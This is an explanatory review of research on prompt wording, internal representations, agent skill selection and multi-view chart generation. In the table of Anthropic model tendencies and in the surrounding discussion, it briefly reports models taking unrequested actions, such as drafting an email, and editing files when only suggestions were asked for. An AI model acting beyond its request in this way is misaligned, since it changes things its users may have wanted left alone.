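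The AG News results contradict their suggestion that decisions based on such small probabilities are more or less random. With the better minimal prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave the labels an average probability of only 0.02%, yet chose the right topic 75.0% of the time, three times the rate expected from guessing. With the better instruction prompts, the average probability was about 500 times as high, but accuracy was 65.7%. Even the weaker minimal prompts, at 65.9%, beat the average instruction prompt, at 62.9%. Label probability may therefore help a developer choose between similar prompts, but it is a poor guide to which format is more accurate.

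Instruction prompts also had lower label-probability scores than minimal prompts for the base versions of Llama-3.2 and Llama-2 on SST2. Pecher and colleagues suspect that the models and the AG News dataset are responsible. On AG News, the label probabilities suggest a narrower cause. With instruction prompts, Llama-3.1-8B gave the science and technology label an average probability of 3.3%, and the other three labels between 7.7% and 11.2%. If it seldom chose that label, it would get most science and technology articles wrong. The exception disappears when the model has to write its answer, with instruction prompts scoring 50.8% and minimal prompts 3.5%. Users see the written answer, so the instruction prompt is still far better in practice.

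### What examples add

Pecher and colleagues also added two worked examples per label to the prompts. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with minimal prompts, accuracy measured by label probability rose from 84.8% to 95.1% on SST2 and from 51.2% to 66.7% on MMLU. The deviation across prompts fell from 4.0 to 0.4 points on SST2 and from 20.7 to 2.4 on MMLU. The examples show the model which answers are allowed and where to put them, though they never state the task. On SST2, the average probability of each label rose from under 1% to about 17%.

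The benefit is less consistent than the paper claims. Examples lowered the base Llama-3.2-3B model's score on SST2 from 82.6% to 56.6%, possibly because they biased it towards "positive", which became more than twice as probable as "negative".

The results for instruction prompts are also hard to interpret. On SST2 and AG News, adding examples barely changed the label probabilities. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the average probability of "negative" went from 22.79% to 22.75%. Four worked examples would normally have a much larger effect, so the examples may not have reached the model in those runs.

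### Does the trouble start in the last layers?

Pecher and colleagues next trained a separate probe on each layer to predict the correct label. Probes on the middle layers of the Llama 3 models were accurate with either kind of prompt, and only slightly less so than when the prompt included examples. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell towards chance in the last layers. They conclude that the models can solve the task internally, and that underspecification causes problems mainly in the final layers.

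The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. Probe accuracy also fell in the last layers with instruction prompts, so underspecification can't be the main reason for the fall. The information was probably still there, too. The model's own label scores are weighted sums of the last layer's activations, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect which label scores highest. When those scores are right 85% of the time, a linear classifier with the same accuracy must exist at the last layer. A probe that performs at chance on the same activations hasn't learned that classifier, perhaps because of how the researchers trained it.

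The good probe results in the middle layers show that the model has the information needed for the answer, but not that it has recognised the request. The probe learns from many correctly labelled reviews which activations go with a bad review, and a model processing "a tedious mess" may well represent the text as negative whether or not the prompt asks about sentiment. The prompt does affect internal processing on harder tasks. On MMLU, where the model must work out an answer and not just register the tone of a text, instruction prompts gave clearly better probe results for Llama-3.1-8B.

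Other work finds differences well before the last layers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the activations h₀ and h₁ that a model produces for two prompts with the same meaning. For small differences, the change in the log-probability of the correct next token has an approximate limit:

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The first factor is how strongly the output reacts to a change in the activations, and the second is how far apart the two prompts' activations are. In Llama-3.2-3B, this distance grew steadily from near 0 in the first layer to about 70 in the last. An image classifier that Liu and Chu examined instead brought the activations for pictures of the same kind closer together over most of its layers. When Liu and Chu forced the distance between prompts to zero at a chosen layer, the language models became less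 sensitive to wording.

These results show that the gap opens gradually, but they may not show that it gets worse. Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's activations to a standard length before measuring distances, but their formula for language models uses raw activations. Activations tend to grow in later layers, which would increase the distance even if the two prompts stayed equally similar. Forcing the activations to match also removes much of the difference by construction, so we should expect sensitivity to drop.

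They also found that in nearly all the models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the correct answer's logit than the question did. This fits well with the MMLU prompts, where the template largely determines whether any answer letter is a likely next token.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how words combine to affect the output. Across 50 open models, small changes to a prompt could greatly alter these combined effects even when the answer stayed the same. Fine-tuning, larger model size and worked examples all made the effects more stable. A prompt may therefore be closer to failing than it appears, even if paraphrasing it doesn't change the answer.

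### A direction that predicts compliance

Pecher and colleagues' probes predict the right answer to a classification task. In an earlier paper, *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) tested whether activations also reveal if a model is about to follow an instruction. They trained probes to separate the cases in which a model complied from those in which it didn't.

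On new tasks with types of instruction seen in training, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes did not generalize to types of instruction missing from their training, so they did not detect a general signal of compliance. A probe trained on keyword rules, for example, would probably be of little use for word limits.

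Steering along the probe's direction raised compliance by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Heo and colleagues also found that the direction was more closely related to a prompt's phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or instruction. This would help explain why rewording a simple word limit can matter so much. But the finding is tentative because it comes from 20 prompts with one type of instruction, tested on two Llama-2 models.

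The signal was slightly stronger in early layers, which fits poorly with the idea that failures arise late in the model. But the two studies measured different things. A model could represent the right answer in its middle layers even though the prompt's phrasing had already made it unlikely to give that answer in the required form. The early signal might also reflect surface features of the prompt that merely correlate with failure.

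Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models contradictory instructions from a developer and a user, and trained probes to predict which one the model would follow. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only the type of conflict, which side gave which instruction and the style of the wording reached 0.80, so the activations added 17 percentage points. Together with Heo and colleagues' results for new instruction types, this baseline suggests that much of a probe's success can be specific to the prompts it was trained on, though neither finding rules out an internal signal.

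Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that the most accurate probe for predicting what a model will do can be nearly useless for steering it. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2% of usable responses on a set of four conflicts. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6%, while steering along an average of four weaker directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

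Steering can also produce false successes. One setting raised measured compliance to 27.6%, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

### How a model represents the task

A single word can determine which task a model does. In an example from *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), models almost never respond with the capital when the prompt contains "Japan" followed by "Label:", but they do much better if the second line is "Capital:". One explanation is that "Capital" makes the model form an internal representation of the task, which later layers apply to "Japan".

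If so, it matters whether instructions and worked examples produce the same representation. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this on about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They used function vectors, which they built in three steps:

1. Run prompts that convey the task, and record the average output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens.
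2. Run prompts that don't convey the task, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Repeat for every head.
3. Add together the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.

They then gave the models a question with no instruction and added the vector about a third of the way through the layers. In the best models, vectors built from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The models evidently could do these tasks and needed only a signal about which one to do.

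Instructions and examples mostly relied on different heads. Of the top 20 for each, only 4 were the same in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. That is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.4 on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which supports the common advice to give a model both an instruction and examples. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector.

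*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that examples change a model's activations in a direction almost perpendicular to its task vector, another representation of the task taken from the activations just before the answer. This is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular too.

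Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for the point at which an instruction takes effect. They ran OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on an instruction followed by a query. They copied the activations at the instruction's last token and inserted them into a run with only a filler token and the query. The correct answer moved up the model's ranking of next tokens, so the copied activations, which they call instruction vectors, already carried information about the task before the models read the query.

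The vectors also still distinguished the tasks when the instructions were reworded. Bigoulaeva and colleagues wrote 200 versions of each instruction, and a probe could identify the task from the activations more than 98% of the time. This makes it less likely that paraphrases fail because the model confuses one task with another, at least with instructions as simple as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." But a probe that distinguishes antonym tasks from comparative tasks may not detect the smaller differences between two wordings that affect whether the model follows a word limit.

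In the 1-billion-parameter models, different instructions activated similar heads in the early layers but different heads in later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the instruction vector selects which later pathway processes the query. Base models also form these vectors, but in their account the vectors can select a pathway only after instruction tuning. This is the most direct support for the idea that a model can represent a task without carrying it out, but it applies mainly to base models, and most people use tuned ones.

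One of their instructions had two parts: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." The full stop after the first sentence contributed more to the answer than the one at the end, and different heads were active at each. The model may therefore have processed the task and the answer format partly separately, which would help to explain how a model can give the right answer in the wrong format. This is only a suggestion, because it rests on a single example in a small model. Davidson and colleagues add little on this point because they left out several classification tasks in which a short instruction did not make the answer format clear.

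All of these tasks have a known answer, usually one word long, that can be found using the prompt or the model's training. They therefore differ from prompts that leave out a requirement. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) come closest to studying such prompts in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, with an experiment on single words. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes and children's stories, after replacing pairs of words with invented ones. For example, "structalade" replaced both "structure" and "marmelade", which made it ambiguous, while "papango" replaced both "papaya" and "mango", which made it a general term like "fruit".

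The models used context to settle on one meaning of the ambiguous words, mainly in the middle layers. General words such as "fruit" stayed general, which is reasonable when nothing in the text indicates which fruit is meant. Larger models may treat "chart" in a manager's request similarly, leaving the type open until they have to draw one. They would then fall back on a default, perhaps one that typicality bias had strengthened. Even when a model detects that a prompt is ambiguous, it often doesn't ask for clarification. If the manager wanted two linked charts but nothing in the prompt or earlier chats suggested it, no probe could recover that preference from the activations.

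## Words that trigger tools, skills and actions

Before an agent produces any output, it chooses which tools and stored instructions to use, and a vague request can make it choose the wrong ones. The choice often depends on a trigger word, a word or phrase that makes a behaviour much more likely. This is clearest with skills, each of which is a folder of written instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing release notes or filling in a court form. Anthropic introduced the format, and many other companies' agents now read it.

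### How an agent chooses a skill

Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, describes the process in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A skill's main file has a name, a description of up to 1,024 characters, and a body of instructions. The agent loads these in stages:

1. At the start of a session, the model receives the name and description of every installed skill, at a cost of about 100 tokens each.
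2. When a request arrives, the model compares it with the descriptions. If one seems to match, the model reads that skill's body.
3. If the body refers to other documents or scripts, the model opens or runs them when the task needs them.

Nothing checks the second step. If the model misses a suitable skill, it carries on with its general knowledge, and the user gets no error message. The user can run the skill directly by typing its name, but only if they know it exists.

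The model chooses a skill before reading its body, so the choice depends almost entirely on the description. Destefanis contrasts two descriptions of a skill for writing release notes, which summarize the changes in a new version of a program. "Handles releases" gives the model very little to match. The better description specifies that the skill drafts notes from the code changes merged between two versions, and lists occasions for using it, such as updating a changelog.

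Suppose a software team installs the skill with the better description, and a product manager types "Update the changelog for version 2.4". The description contains both "changelog" and "version", so the model will very probably load the skill. It then collects the merged changes and applies the team's rules, including one to leave out features that are still switched off.

The next month the manager types "Write something for customers about what's new since June". The same skill would help, but the request doesn't mention a release, version or changelog. The model will load the skill if it connects "what's new since June" with changes between two versions. Otherwise, it will probably look through the recent changes and write a fluent email, which may announce a feature that customers can't use yet. The manager will have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

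### Finding a skill that the request does not name

In *SkillReason*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3,729 requests like the manager's second one, each with one correct skill. They collected 69,138 public skills from GitHub and kept 61,228 after removing broken and empty ones. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, picked out specialised skills and wrote a request for each. The request had to state what the user wanted without pointing too directly to the skill, its core capability or the full procedure. The researchers then removed duplicates and requests that a similar skill could answer equally well. Two models reviewed the remaining requests, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed.

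In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to keep an industrial robot arm on its path when its load changes often. A search based on surface similarity may return a general path-tracking skill, but the user needs one that models the changing load.

The benchmark tests retrievers, programs that search a library of skills. Most of them convert the request q and each skill document s into unit vectors, e(q) and e(s), and rank the skills by the similarity h(q, s) = e(q) · e(s). Recall@k is the share of requests for which the correct skill is among the first k results.

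| Retriever | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches shared words) | 21.3% | 37.4% |
| SkillRouter-0.6B (trained to find skills) | 28.0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (general purpose) | 29.9% | 53.7% |
| Octen-Embedding-8B (general purpose) | 50.5% | 76.3% |
| SkillReason-0.6B | 45.2% | 69.0% |
| SkillReason-4B | 53.6% | 78.8% |

SkillRouter's results suggest that a retriever can learn to depend on explicit terms. On SkillRet, an older benchmark whose requests average 173 words and often describe the procedure, SkillRouter ranked a correct skill first for 51.7% of requests, versus 41.0% for the general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size. On the new requests, which average 33 words, it did slightly worse than Qwen3. A second specialised retriever showed the same reversal.

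Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by training their retriever on written reasoning. For each training request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a passage about the capabilities the task required. The retriever learned to find the right skill from the request alone, q, and from the request with the reasoning attached, q̃. Another part of the training pushed the first ranking towards the second by minimising

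T² · D_KL(p(· | q̃) ‖ p(· | q)).

Here p(· | x) is the probability the retriever gives each candidate skill for input x, D_KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and T controls how smooth the probabilities are. In a second stage, the model wrote its own reasoning and received a higher reward when that reasoning widened the gap in similarity between the correct skill and the closest wrong one.

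For the smaller model, ordinary training on pairs of requests and skills raised recall@1 from 29.9% to 35.2%. The steps that used reasoning added another 10 points, bringing it to 45.2%. Reasoning may have contributed slightly less than that, because the second stage, which added 2.9 points, also used training requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten to be less explicit. Some of those 2.9 points could come from practice on requests that resembled the test.

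All of this reasoning takes place during training. When the trained model also wrote out its reasoning before each search, recall@1 was 44.7%, no better than when it searched directly. An agent without this training might still find more skills by reasoning about the request first.

These recall figures don't measure how often a coding agent misses an installed skill. Such an agent usually chooses among dozens of skills, not 61,228, and a language model makes the choice by reading the descriptions. But real requests can be vaguer than the ones in the benchmark. A user might ask only for "something for customers", for example. BM25, which matches only shared words, ranked the correct skill first for a fifth of the benchmark's requests, so many of them must contain distinctive terms. One request mentions the testing tool Vitest and "global variables", and its skill is called "vitest-environment-globals-setups".

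Missing a relevant skill can make a model much less accurate. Jiang and colleagues also ran five language models on SRA-Bench, a collection of tasks in medicine, mathematics, coding and other areas. Giving each model the correct skill raised its accuracy by 16 to 25 percentage points. When the models were given the top result from the best SkillReason search instead, they scored within about two points of their accuracy with the correct skill.

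### Descriptions padded with trigger phrases

Authors who want an agent to choose their skill can add more trigger phrases to its description. *@SKILLS* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 56,804 skills in public repositories in July 2026 and examined the descriptions of popular ones. Some consist mostly of conditions for use, such as that the model must read the skill before opening a file, use it whenever the prompt mentions a certain name, and not skip it because the task looks short. The main skill from Stripe, a payments company, has about 150 words of such conditions. In the examples examined, these descriptions used roughly 20 times as many tokens as plain ones.

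Each skill author has a good reason to pad their description, but the drawbacks affect everyone. The descriptions of all installed skills stay in the model's context for every message, relevant or not. In one working set-up with 18 skills, they took up 1,500 to 2,000 tokens per message. Padding also gives the model more text to compare with the request, which could make the other skills harder to pick out.

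Yin and colleagues argue that an agent can choose skills reliably only when it has fewer than a hundred, but they did not measure this limit. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which the best model followed only 68% of 500 simultaneous instructions. Choosing one relevant description from a list is a different and probably easier task, and they accept that the evidence is only suggestive. They are also promoting an alternative protocol that lets users load a skill by typing its path. This makes activation certain for a user who knows which skill to load. The product manager who didn't think of the word "changelog" would first need a reason to search for the skill, and would then have to find it.

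Making descriptions longer may also be the wrong way to fix missed activations. Saha and Hemanth (2026), in *Skilldex*, attribute most of them to descriptions that are too short, generic or badly worded. Their software scores skills out of 100 and deducts ten points if the description has fewer than 30 words. The 27-word description that Destefanis recommends for release notes would lose those points, but Stripe's 150-word description would not. Word count is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to whether a description covers the ways people phrase the request.

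### Misses and false alarms

A description that matches more requests will also match some that don't need the skill. The counts below are invented to show this trade-off. They assume 1,000 requests to the software team's agent, 100 of which need the release-notes skill.

| Description | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Handles releases" | 40 | 60 | 5 |
| States the task and when to use the skill | 80 | 20 | 15 |
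| Adds a long list of trigger phrases | 95 | 5 | 150 |

The padded description gets the most hits, but only 95 of its 245 activations (39%) are correct, compared with 80 of 95 (84%) for the second description. It gains 15 hits but adds 135 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm.

Some false alarms may well be acceptable for a skill that checks code for security holes, because each one mainly uses the tokens needed to read the skill's body. Yin and colleagues put that at about 1,200 to 3,700 tokens for a typical skill. Even a few false alarms could be unacceptable for a skill that publishes release notes. Destefanis advises skill authors to turn off automatic activation for actions that the model should never start on its own. He recommends a hook for any step that must happen every time. A hook is a command that the surrounding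 software runs at a fixed point, regardless of what the model decides.

Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026), in *SKILLAXE*, score descriptions for both kinds of error without running any requests. Their program extracts the phrases that describe when to use a skill and those that describe when not to. It converts each phrase, together with the sentence around it, into a vector e. The distance between two phrases a and b is d(a, b) = 1 − cos(eₐ, e_b), and the program calculates three scores from these distances:

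- **Coverage breadth** is the average distance between pairs of phrases that describe valid uses. A low value suggests that the skill will activate for only a narrow set of requests, causing misses.
- **Negative specificity** takes the distance from each exclusion to the nearest valid use and averages the results. A low value suggests that the model will confuse exclusions with valid uses, causing false alarms.
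- **Boundary sharpness** is the smallest distance between any exclusion and any valid use. It reveals a single confusing pair that an average would hide.

If a description has two exclusions, the first at a distance of 0.7 from the nearest valid use and the second at 0.1, its negative specificity is 0.4 and its boundary sharpness is 0.1, so the second exclusion is the one to rewrite.

The scores measure wording and do not count actual misses or false alarms. Adding unrelated trigger phrases would increase coverage breadth, so a description could score higher through the padding that Yin and colleagues complain about. A useful exclusion may also need to be close to a valid use. For example, "Not for press releases" belongs in a release-notes skill because the two are easy to confuse, but it would probably lower the other two scores.

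Gautam and colleagues have a model rewrite skills using the trigger scores and three other diagnostics. On 77 tasks, this raised the pass rate of skills written by a language model from 32.5% to 41.6%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from better triggers, because the rewriting used all four diagnostics and each skill was written for the task it was tested on.

A team can count the errors in its own skills more directly. It could write twenty requests that need a skill but avoid its terms, and twenty that use those terms for another purpose, then run each request several times and record whether the skill loads.

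### When "suggest" produces only suggestions

The wording of a request can also determine whether an agent acts. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic warns that a user who types "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even if they wanted edits. It recommends a direct instruction, such as "Change this function to improve its performance." Anthropic also notes that customers who liked how earlier models went beyond the request may now have to ask for this. For example, it expands the prompt "Create an analytics dashboard" with a request for as many relevant features and interactions as possible. Both examples remain in the current guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2.

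It is debatable whether the model fails when it only makes suggestions. Many colleagues, if asked to suggest changes, would list some and wait for approval. But people also use "can you suggest" as a polite way to ask for the work itself, and a colleague who had been making edits for them all afternoon would probably understand that. If the model only makes suggestions when the user wanted edits, the user has to send one more message, whereas an unwanted edit may take some effort to find and undo.

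Developers can choose in advance, for all their users, whether the model should act or only advise when a request is unclear. Anthropic provides two alternative paragraphs for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. One makes editing the default and has the model infer the most useful action when the request is unclear. The other limits the model to information and recommendations until the user clearly asks for changes.

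Later guides describe literal reading as a general trait. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model does not infer requests the user didn't make or extend an instruction about one item to others. If a user asks for a certain format in the first section of a document, the model may not apply it to the rest. The trait is stronger at low effort. Effort is a setting that controls how much work the model does, including how many files it reads and tools it uses (Anthropic, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes that model in almost the same words.

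A loose instruction that used to work can fail with a more literal model. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a code reviewer prompted with "don't nitpick" or "only report high-severity issues". Opus 4.8 finds more bugs than earlier models, but it may follow such an instruction more strictly and leave out real bugs that it rates as minor. The developer then sees fewer reported bugs and may conclude that the new model is worse. The guide recommends a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result.

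### From too little tool use to too much

Developers often used emphatic instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." to stop earlier models from underusing tools. Anthropic's current guide warns that this wording may cause Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to overuse tools and skills, because they respond more strongly to the system prompt than their predecessors. The guide recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead. For Opus 4.6, it also advises developers to remove instructions to use a tool "if in doubt". The 2025 guide did not contain this warning.

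Later models did not all become more eager to use tools. The tendencies in this table come from Anthropic's guides, including Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*:

| Model | Tendency | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | May overuse tools and skills if the prompt is emphatic | Use plain wording |
| Opus 4.8 | Favours reasoning over calling tools | Raise the effort setting, or explain when and how to use the tool |
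| Sonnet 5 | Uses tools more readily than Sonnet 4.6, but less so with its reasoning turned off | Add an instruction if reasoning is off |
| Fable 5 | Occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email | State what the model should not do |

One model can make both kinds of error. Fable 5 sometimes takes unrequested actions, but it rarely uses a tool for sending messages to the user unless instructed to in the system prompt, even when the tool's description states its purpose. Anthropic also reports that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse.

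This history suggests that padding skill descriptions may backfire, since they become part of the system prompt. If an author wrote "don't skip this" for a model that overlooked skills, a newer model that follows such instructions more strictly may use the skill when it isn't needed. Anthropic's warning supports this, although it gives no figures. OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.5, to drop instructions that only older models needed, would apply here too. Skill descriptions therefore need retesting with each new model.

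### Who has to spell things out

Reading prompts literally makes a model more predictable. Anthropic recommends it for extracting data and for automated pipelines with carefully tuned prompts. A company that processes ten thousand invoices wants each one handled the same way, and a model that corrected a figure because it looked wrong could do serious damage. Predictability also matters more as agents gain access to email, files and payments.

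The disadvantage is that users have to know what to ask for and which words to use. Wen and colleagues' log of researchers' queries showed that many don't know the precise term. These users would also gain the most from a skill, since someone who knows what a changelog is can probably write a decent one without help.

Careful planning reduces this burden but does not remove it. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable is the first model with which the quality of the work is limited by its author's ability to clarify what the request left open. Some of those gaps appeared only deep into the work. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that users' omissions may matter more with a more capable model.

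It seems reasonable for an agent to interpret requests generously when it looks for relevant instructions, and strictly when it is about to change, send or delete something. If the agent loads the release-notes skill when the manager asks for "something for customers about what's new", it does the requested task better and does nothing extra. But if it edits a file when the user asked for suggestions, it changes something the user may have wanted to leave alone.

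## One view where several were wanted: charts, dashboards and images

A manager who types "Show me sales by region and over time" may want two linked charts. A model can reasonably answer with a single line chart that has one line per region. That chart fits the wording, but it isn't the multi-view layout (several coordinated charts, panels or camera angles) that the manager had in mind.

The single chart has at least three possible explanations. The request has no phrase such as "dashboard" or "side by side" to indicate that more than one view is wanted. The model may have learned mainly from single charts and so draw one by default. Or it may be unable to build two linked charts, however clearly the manager asks. Adding "as two linked charts" to the prompt would supply the missing phrase and should override a default, but it would not help a model that can't build the links.

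There is little evidence about what training data contain. Van den Brandt, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Authoring of Interactive Multiview Visualizations in Genomics*, reviewed existing collections of chart requests, such as VisEval and MatPlotBench, and found that they mostly pair each request with a single view. But those are mainly test sets, and training data could differ. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MV-Bench*, suggest that training data consist mostly of self-contained pieces of code, such as one chart or one on-screen control, but they did not examine any. If they are right, typicality bias could make single charts even more dominant.

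### A system in which "with" means one view

Developers sometimes write rules that make a particular word decide the number of views. *Raiven* (Irger, Hugie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns plain requests into charts and 3D scientific images, and includes the instructions given to its language model. Many of these instructions concern medical scans. A volume rendering shows a scan as a semi-transparent solid, and a slice shows a flat cut through it.

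| Wording of the request | What the rules produce |
|---|---|
| "Volume with slice", or any "X with Y" | One view with two layers |
| "Layered" | One view with several layers |
| A volume and a slice, listed as separate items | Two views |
| "Linked slice" | A separate view for the slice |
| "Triplanar", "three slices" or "XY/XZ/YZ slices" | Three cuts at right angles to each other |
| "A slice" | One cut |
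| "Interactive scatterplot" | One view in which the user can select points |

A single word can therefore change the layout. "A volume with a slice" gives one view, but adding "linked" before "slice" gives two. The rules give no fixed meaning to "and", the word that made the sales request ambiguous. "Histogram and KDE" (a KDE is a smoothed curve of the same data) gives one view with two layers, but a volume and a slice listed separately give two views.

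Any system needs some convention here, and most of these rules are sensible. People who ask for a map with bubbles want the bubbles on the map. The general rule fits "a map with a bar chart" less well, since most people would probably picture two views. Users can't see the rules, so they can't know that "with" matters.

Raiven shows how a trigger word can be deliberately built into a product, but not whether language models learn the same associations without such instructions.

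### What Raiven asks about, and what it doesn't

Raiven does not draw anything until its language model, ChatGPT 5.2, has filled in a schema, a structured form that describes the whole output. A separate prompt handles each part of the form:

1. **Task.** The model summarises the request in a short paragraph.
2. **Data.** Raiven reads the uploaded files and records the names and types of the columns. The model never sees the values.
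3. **Views and layers.** The model proposes the views and assigns a dataset to each layer. If there are several similar datasets and the choice is unclear, Raiven asks.
4. **Marks.** The model picks a type for each layer, such as bar, line or slice. If the request neither names nor implies a type, Raiven asks for one.
5. **Encoding.** The model assigns columns to axes and colours. If the user hasn't named a column that the chart needs, Raiven asks for it.
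6. **Selections and links.** The model records any links between views that the user requested.

Raiven checks most of these parts before moving on. A final prompt translates the completed form into a short program in Raiven's own language. A compiler, which contains no language model, then turns that program into the chart, and the same program always gives the same chart.

If the manager uploaded one sales file and typed the usual request, the model would probably choose a line chart, because its instructions treat "show over time" as a request for one. Raiven would then ask for any columns it still needed and draw the chart. It would not ask how many views the manager wanted, because its only question about views is which dataset each should use. It would not ask about links either, because the last step asks the user nothing and includes links only if the user requested them.

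Irger and colleagues deliberately made links between charts explicit. Selecting data in one chart might filter a second chart or only highlight points in it, and they argue that the user should decide which. This is a good reason for a system to ask the user instead of guessing.

Raiven may not always ask the clarifying questions the paper describes. In one example, a neuroscientist wants a slice of a head scan, and the paper reports that Raiven would have asked for the slice's orientation if the request had omitted it. But the language reference gives the XY plane as the default, and the printed prompt for the encoding step accepts slices without further details.

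### Scoring several views at once

To compare Raiven with general-purpose models, Irger and colleagues devised a score called VMPC, short for Visualization Multi-view Prompt Compliance. For each view v that the prompt requests, a grader gives 1 or 0 on five criteria:

- Vᵥ: the view has a place on the page.
- Mᵥ: it shows the right type of mark, such as bars or a 3D surface.
- Eᵥ: the right columns and colours appear.
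- Hᵥ: the data are real and not invented.
- Lᵥ: any requested link works. If the prompt requested none, this is 1.

For a prompt that requests N views, the score is

VMPC = X · (1 / 5N) · Σᵥ (Vᵥ + Mᵥ + Eᵥ + Hᵥ + Lᵥ),

where X is 1 if the page shows at least one view and 0 if it doesn't.

One prompt in the benchmark requests two views of a head CT scan: a pink isosurface (a surface through all points of equal density) and a pink histogram of the intensities. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a page with two faint frames containing only a loading message. Two of the three graders accepted the frames as views, so V averaged 0.67. M and E were 0. H was 1 because a blank view contains no invented data, and L was 1 because the prompt requested no link. Each view scored 0.67 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.67, and the total was 5.33 out of 10, or 0.53. The same output scores 0.6 in an appendix that uses the majority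 vote on each criterion instead of the average.

So a page with no content can get more than half marks, while a view missing from the page gets zero on all five criteria under the printed rubric. If the manager had plainly asked for two charts and received one perfect chart, the score would be 5 out of 10, or 0.50, slightly less than for Gemini's two empty frames. If the manager had also asked for a link, the score would be 0.40. Most people would prefer one correct chart to two blank boxes, so an average VMPC doesn't measure how useful the outputs were.

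The benchmark has 100 prompts, each run once:

| Prompts | Raiven | ChatGPT 5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary charts (40) | 0.990 | 0.972 | 0.974 | 0.885 |
| Scientific images (30) | 0.989 | 0.410 | 0.369 | 0.398 |
| Both kinds together (30) | 0.985 | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.682 |
| All (100) | 0.988 | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.678 |

Raiven also took about 20 seconds per prompt, compared with 48 to 115 seconds for the others, and cost about 5 cents, compared with 10 to 28.

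Irger and colleagues wrote every prompt so that it and its dataset fully specified the output, so low scores reflect an inability to produce that output rather than a misreading of the request. The models struggled mostly with scientific data formats. All three general-purpose models scored zero when asked for a single volume rendering of a skull, but Claude got full marks for a three-by-three grid of flow patterns at nine points in time, so producing several panels was evidently not the obstacle. On ordinary charts, which are what a sales manager needs, ChatGPT and Gemini scored within 0.02 of Raiven.

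The comparison also favours Raiven somewhat, because the prompts cover what its language can express and the graders were among the paper's authors. However, their scores correlated closely with an independent model's (0.92), and a gap of nearly 0.6 on scientific images is too large for generous marking to explain.

### Experts who used the wrong word

Seven visualization researchers (three PhD students and four postdocs) also compared Raiven with their favourite AI tools. Six chose a version of Claude. Each participant had to recreate a dashboard from a printed picture. Irger and colleagues gave no typed instructions, so that participants couldn't copy them into the prompt.

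Several of these experts used the wrong term, asking for a "bar chart" when the picture showed a histogram, or for a "volume" when they meant an isosurface. Raiven and the other tools took the words literally. The participants had rated their own expertise at 4.43 out of 5 on average, so a manager with no training in charts would presumably make these mistakes more often.

It is debatable whether the tools should have been expected to infer what the person wanted. None of them had access to the printed picture. However, a bar chart compares categories, while a histogram shows how often values fall into each range, so a request for a "bar chart" of a single numeric column is a fairly strong hint that the person wants a histogram, and a colleague would probably have asked. A request for a "volume" contains no such hint, because a volume rendering is a normal thing to want.

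Some participants who used their own tools also received static pictures when the task called for linked, interactive views. The study doesn't report whether they had asked for the links. Someone who copies a layout from paper could easily forget to mention an interaction, so it's unclear whether the participants left out the request or the tools couldn't fulfill it. However, the general-purpose tools often missed parts of a request that participants had stated correctly.

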